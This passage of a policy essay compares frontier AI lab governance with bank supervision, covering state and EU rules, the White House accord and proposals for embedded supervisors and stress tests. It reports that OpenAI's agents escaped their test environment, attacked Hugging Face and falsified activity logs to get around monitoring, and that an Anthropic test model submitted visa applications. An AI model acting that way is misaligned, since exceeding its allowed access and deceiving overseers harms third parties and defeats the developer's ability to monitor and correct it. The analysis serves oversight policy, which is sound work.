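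AI also changes faster than bank models. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the 2011 bank guidance lasted 15 years. A year-long validation would be too slow for a lab, so labs are less likely to adopt slow reviews and more likely to automate their checks. Banks already monitor their trading risks daily, and labs can use automated monitoring in a similar way. The pace of change doesn't explain why labs lack an audit department, because that department's role stays much the same when the model changes.

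Competition is a more serious objection. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to delay a launch for three months of extra testing, which would reduce each lab's own expected losses by $500 million. Waiting costs a lab $200 million if its rival also waits, but $1 billion if the rival launches and takes its customers. If the lab thinks the chance that its rival will wait is *q*, delay makes financial sense only when:

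*q* × $200 million + (1 − *q*) × $1 billion < $500 million, so *q* > 62.5%

Each lab would wait if it were confident the other would, but neither can easily check. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it admits it will often lack the information to tell. In August the leading labs signed a joint letter about "pacing" frontier development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

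Labs also have expensive commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing, some of it for years ahead. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to keep selling new models.

Banks compete too, and before the 2008 crisis many relaxed their lending standards to keep up with rivals. International capital rules, first agreed in 1988, were partly meant to stop banks from gaining an advantage by holding less capital. Even governments as hostile to each other as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. A common minimum standard for labs would be harder to enforce across borders, but competition is a reason to apply the rules to every lab rather than a sign that the rules are unsuitable.

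Racing also explains some missing controls better than others. A lab that pauses can lose its lead, and monitoring uses computing power that the lab could sell or use for research. An internal audit department costs very little by comparison and needn't delay anything, yet seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention one. Neglect or a dislike of being checked is a more plausible explanation for that omission.

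Finally, a bank needs a charter, or licence, to operate, but a lab doesn't need one to train a model. Some laws and agreements now bind labs, but regulators have no charter to revoke. This makes labs less likely to adopt controls they would rather avoid. The threat of losing a charter is easy to overrate, though. The Swiss regulator hesitated to use its strongest power against Credit Suisse, and bank examiners mostly rely on milder measures, such as written findings with deadlines. A government could give inspectors similar powers over labs without licensing the labs first.

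## What each view predicts for frontier labs, and the record so far

The three explanations make different predictions about which controls frontier labs will adopt, and when. Several governments have written rules for these labs, and the labs have promised outsiders more access, so the explanations can now be tested on labs as well as on banks.

### Predictions that could fail

If examiners cause good controls, a lab's controls will improve after outsiders gain continuing access to its records and the power to demand changes. A duty to publish a safety policy should improve them much less. The prediction is wrong if controls improve just as much under publication duties alone, or if inspectors spend two years inside a lab and its managers still overrule internal objections as often as before.

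If losses and customers matter more than regulation, labs will adopt the controls that serve their own interests first. They will start with data security and reliability, which customers pay for, then contain models that could damage the lab itself, and only then address harm to people who never use their products. They should also add controls quickly after an expensive accident, whatever the law requires. This view is wrong if labs address harm to non-users before risks to themselves.

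If regulation mostly produces documents, each new law will bring more frameworks, reports and committees, while labs' ability to detect and stop a dangerous model lags behind. This view fails if outsiders test the controls in those documents and usually find that they work.

The events of 2026 came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. California's law took effect in January, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and the labs promised outsiders access in September. Any of the three could explain an improvement in the autumn.

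### What the rules require

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and build very large models. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which partly makes up for the lack of an examiner.

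New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which examines the state's banks and insurers. If the office starts asking labs for internal records the way the department's examiners ask banks, New York will be a good test of the examiner view.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

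The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finalised in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself, so it is the closest of these bodies to an examiner.

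| Measure | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | The state attorney general, who can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reporting | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
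| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report incidents | The AI Office, which can test models |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, a checking team, an auditor and a board committee | Auditors hired by the companies |

The European rules probably leave the research model behind the July attack largely unregulated. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools a lab builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime.

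California's duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but a company could argue at length about whether that showed such a risk.

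### What the fines can buy

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Suppose a lab could publish a risk assessment for $200,000 of staff time and thinks it has a 30% chance of a $1 million fine if it doesn't. The expected fine is $300,000, which is more than the cost of publishing, so the lab publishes the assessment.

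Now suppose the lab's framework also promises to monitor all its research models, which would cost $20 million. Breaking that promise would be cheaper even if a $1 million fine were certain. These fines are large enough to make a lab produce a document but too small to make it pay for an expensive control, so they favour the outcome the documents view predicts.

European fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, and a 2% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $30 million. Monitoring would then be worth $20 million to the lab, if the AI Office could detect that it was missing. But the AI Office has had the power to impose fines for only about four months, so it is too early to judge how labs will respond.

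### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 lets each lab write its own rules and then requires the lab to follow them. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers, and so broke the law at least three times. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the allegation may never reach a court. Three maximum fines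 would total $3 million, or 0.01% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise that month.

Some of the best evidence for the documents view comes from OpenAI. It published a framework that covered loss of control in the same month that its engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic from their agents, and two months later the agents attacked another company.

The case also shows that published documents have some value, because an outsider found the missing tiers by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it published. A lab can avoid such embarrassment by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. If labs use vaguer language in their next framework revisions, SB 53 will have increased the number of documents but lowered their quality.

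### Investigators who arrive after the damage

California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of its ongoing investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

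California sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The laws cited on its title page are California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53.

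*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. No court has tested the lawsuit's claims. A bank examiner would not normally need a subpoena to see such records and could have asked for them in May. An examiner might still have missed the danger, as OpenAI's own engineers did.

In September *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, people at OpenAI could see a problem but lacked the standing to get it fixed. An inspector might have strengthened their position, but there was no inspector, so we can't tell from this episode.

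### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control at a company: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

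This is close to a bank's three lines of defence, except that an outside auditor replaces the bank examiner. That matters because the company chooses its auditor. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Under the accord, the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

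If the six companies meet these deadlines, they will have created several governance bodies in about four months without being legally required to. This would be a real change for OpenAI and Meta, which both scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's study of frameworks. It would also fit the documents view, because a company can appoint a team and an auditor without changing how it trains a model. By mid-2027 it may be clearer whether an auditor has found a serious fault and whether the company delayed anything to fix it.

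The federal government has also asked for information without taking the power to act on it. A June 2026 executive order lets labs give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models for a voluntary 30-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't use the review to approve or block a launch. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

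A White House task force began a 120-day review of AI policy on 15 October, which should end in mid-February. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force plans a system for labs to report hacks and other failures, and its leaders have warned that they won't tolerate "delayed notification". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) found no sign that its first meeting had discussed new laws or rules. The warning will therefore have little effect unless labs expect consequences for ignoring it.

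### What has changed labs' behaviour so far

Most of the clear improvements in 2026 came after accidents. After the July attack, OpenAI paused training and tightened its monitoring, and Anthropic searched its own test records, both without an examiner telling them to. The timing favours the loss view, since the attack damaged OpenAI's own systems and reputation and led to a lawsuit. The timing also counts against SB 53 as a cause, because the law had already been in force for six months.

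The order in which labs adopted controls fits the loss view less well. In May 2025 Anthropic added filters to stop its newest model from helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI took similar steps that summer. Business customers gain almost nothing from such filters, so on this view labs should have added them last. Both companies added them a year before either reliably contained its own models during testing.

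A defender of the loss view can reply that a biological attack traced to a chatbot could ruin the company that made it. California also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but omits or removes them during experiments. That would make sense for a company that worries mainly about what customers and journalists can see. But labs' founders and staff often talk about catastrophic risk, and some of them would probably want these safeguards even if they didn't benefit the company. None of the three explanations accounts for that motive, which is a reason to expect labs to differ from banks.

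The evidence on outside access is the thinnest. Outside researchers reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, and the company has improved it since, but the July attack alone was reason enough to do so. OpenAI's embedded assessors arrived only in November, and their access is limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues list three things that bank supervisors have and such evaluators lack: pay that doesn't come from the company they inspect, an agreed process for escalating from questions to orders, and the power to halt an activity. If the assessors achieve little, a defender of the examiner view could fairly say that examination hasn't been tried yet, because these things were missing. But if they achieve a lot without them, access may matter more than authority.

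### Supervision by contract first

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs agree to supervision by contract while governments write the law. Participating labs would pay into a common fund, which would pay for a supervisory team inside each lab. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

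The supervisor could also stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. These powers would start only after an agreed number of labs had joined, so that the first lab to sign would not be penalised.

Their precedent is the New York clearing house, where banks settled payments with each other in the nineteenth century. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Statutory supervisors later took over this work.

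A contract binds only those who sign it, and a lab facing a stop order on years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad. The clearing house had this problem in 1903, when it told trust companies to hold more cash if they wanted to keep using its system. The trust companies competed with banks under looser rules, and most of them left. In 1907, a panic spread through New York's trust companies and helped persuade Congress to create the Federal Reserve.

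Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this objection. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with unsupervised labs, but they expect this to bind only "the willing". They think legislation will eventually be necessary, and that until then the contract would give supervisors practice.

The clearing house's members also lent to each other in a crisis, so each had a direct reason to find out whether the others were sound. Labs would lack that reason because they don't normally cover the losses from each other's failures. Cloud providers could supply some of the missing pressure by cutting off unsupervised labs, but several of the largest providers also build or invest in frontier models.

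### Buffers and stress tests

After 2008, regulators worried less about whether each bank was safe and more about risks that many banks shared. Mehta proposes a similar focus on shared risks for models that labs use internally. A government clearing house would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures from labs and researchers, and send them to expert groups that already have plans. A trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may also work at others, so a quick warning could help them all.

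The proposal also adapts the capital buffer. Instead of setting aside money, a lab whose model looked riskier would have to isolate it from networks, limit its tools, release it more slowly or pay for more independent testing. Labs whose failure could affect the whole sector would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do, and requirements would tighten for all labs when capabilities were advancing unusually fast.

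Mehta estimates how much damage a model could do by multiplying three numbers:

risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from zero to one, where one is the autonomy of the most autonomous system in the sector or the reach of the most widely used. Suppose a research model has 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of only 0.01 because it is in a closed test environment. Multiplying the three gives a score of 0.8. If the model can escape and its true reach is 0.3, the score should be 24, thirty times as high.

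OpenAI's July attack was this kind of mistake. Mehta would partly correct for it by setting a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the score would be 8, which is safer but only a third of the true figure.

Another measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts as 1 and an hour using only the public interface counts as 0.2. If fully independent outsiders spent 500 hours testing a model, their work would count as 100 hours with public access and 500 with full access. This gives labs a useful incentive to open their systems to outsiders, since doing so could raise their scores.

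The German banks' risk estimates were lower where that saved them capital, which is a good reason to doubt such scores. Labs would have a similar reason to report low autonomy and reach, and nobody could check their figures against past catastrophes as researchers checked the banks' figures against defaults. Mehta replies that banks' risk figures are also estimates and have still been useful. Mehta would also have the controls tightened immediately after a dangerous test result, whatever the scores showed. That helps, but someone outside the lab would still need to calculate the scores.

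Stress tests deal with this problem better. In the US version, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates each large bank's losses using its own models rather than the bank's. An inspector could similarly stage an escape at a lab without warning and time the response. A drill could have shown, without the danger, that OpenAI was slow to respond to alerts, as it was in September.

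A drill tests only the scenarios its designers think of. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay near zero, but they rose sharply that year and contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023. Inspectors could reduce this problem by using several scenarios, including some based on real incidents at other labs. A shared reporting system could also supply those incidents.

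### Principles that harden into rules

US bank regulators took 14 years, from 1997 to 2011, to go from a bulletin on credit scores to guidance on all kinds of models. The White House accord could develop in the same gradual way. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

Starting with broad principles lets regulators learn what works before they require it. But principles can stay vague for years, and a wait of 14 years would be far too long for frontier AI. Firms can also read requirements into them that aren't there, as small banks did when they came to treat yearly validation as compulsory. Mehta recommends reviewing the reporting rules in his proposal at least once a year, with a faster process for urgent changes, and notes that international bank capital rules have also gone through several versions.

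A bigger difficulty is that no official has seen models fail inside many labs, as the examiners behind the OCC's principles had inside many banks. If companies write their minimum standards in January without that kind of experience to draw on, those standards will probably describe what each company already does. Regulators could improve them later, but only if officials can learn from the labs' auditors and incident reports.

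### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is closer to the FDA's review of medical devices than to bank supervision. A review at release would miss accidents during training, such as the one in July.

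The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems before release. But the government might not be able to hire evaluators who understand what they see, since frontier labs pay far more than any government. New York City's agency lacked expertise in AI and missed most of the possible breaches of the hiring law that state auditors found.

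Bank examiners also earn less than many of the people they examine, but the studies from Portugal and the United States suggest that they still change what banks do. An evaluator can ask why nobody investigated an alert without knowing how to build a frontier model. But judging whether a model is hiding its abilities requires rare skills, so evaluators would probably need paid help from outside experts, and rules would probably be needed to stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the labs.

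The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This works the way the loss view describes, since a lab that has to pay for an attack like the one on Hugging Face has more reason to prevent it. Liability would still work poorly for disasters that cost more than a lab is worth. OpenAI's reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion doesn't remove this problem, because most of that value would vanish after a catastrophe.

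Supporters can answer that most accidents will be much smaller, and that evaluators could concentrate on the rare ones that liability can't deter. Liability and evaluation could also correct each other's faults. Evaluators could require tests that a lab's lawyers would rather avoid and, if the law allowed it, read the results confidentially.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, evaluators would not start until the second half of 2028. If liability began earlier, researchers could compare how labs behaved before and after evaluators started, but it would be much harder to tell which measure had worked if both began together.
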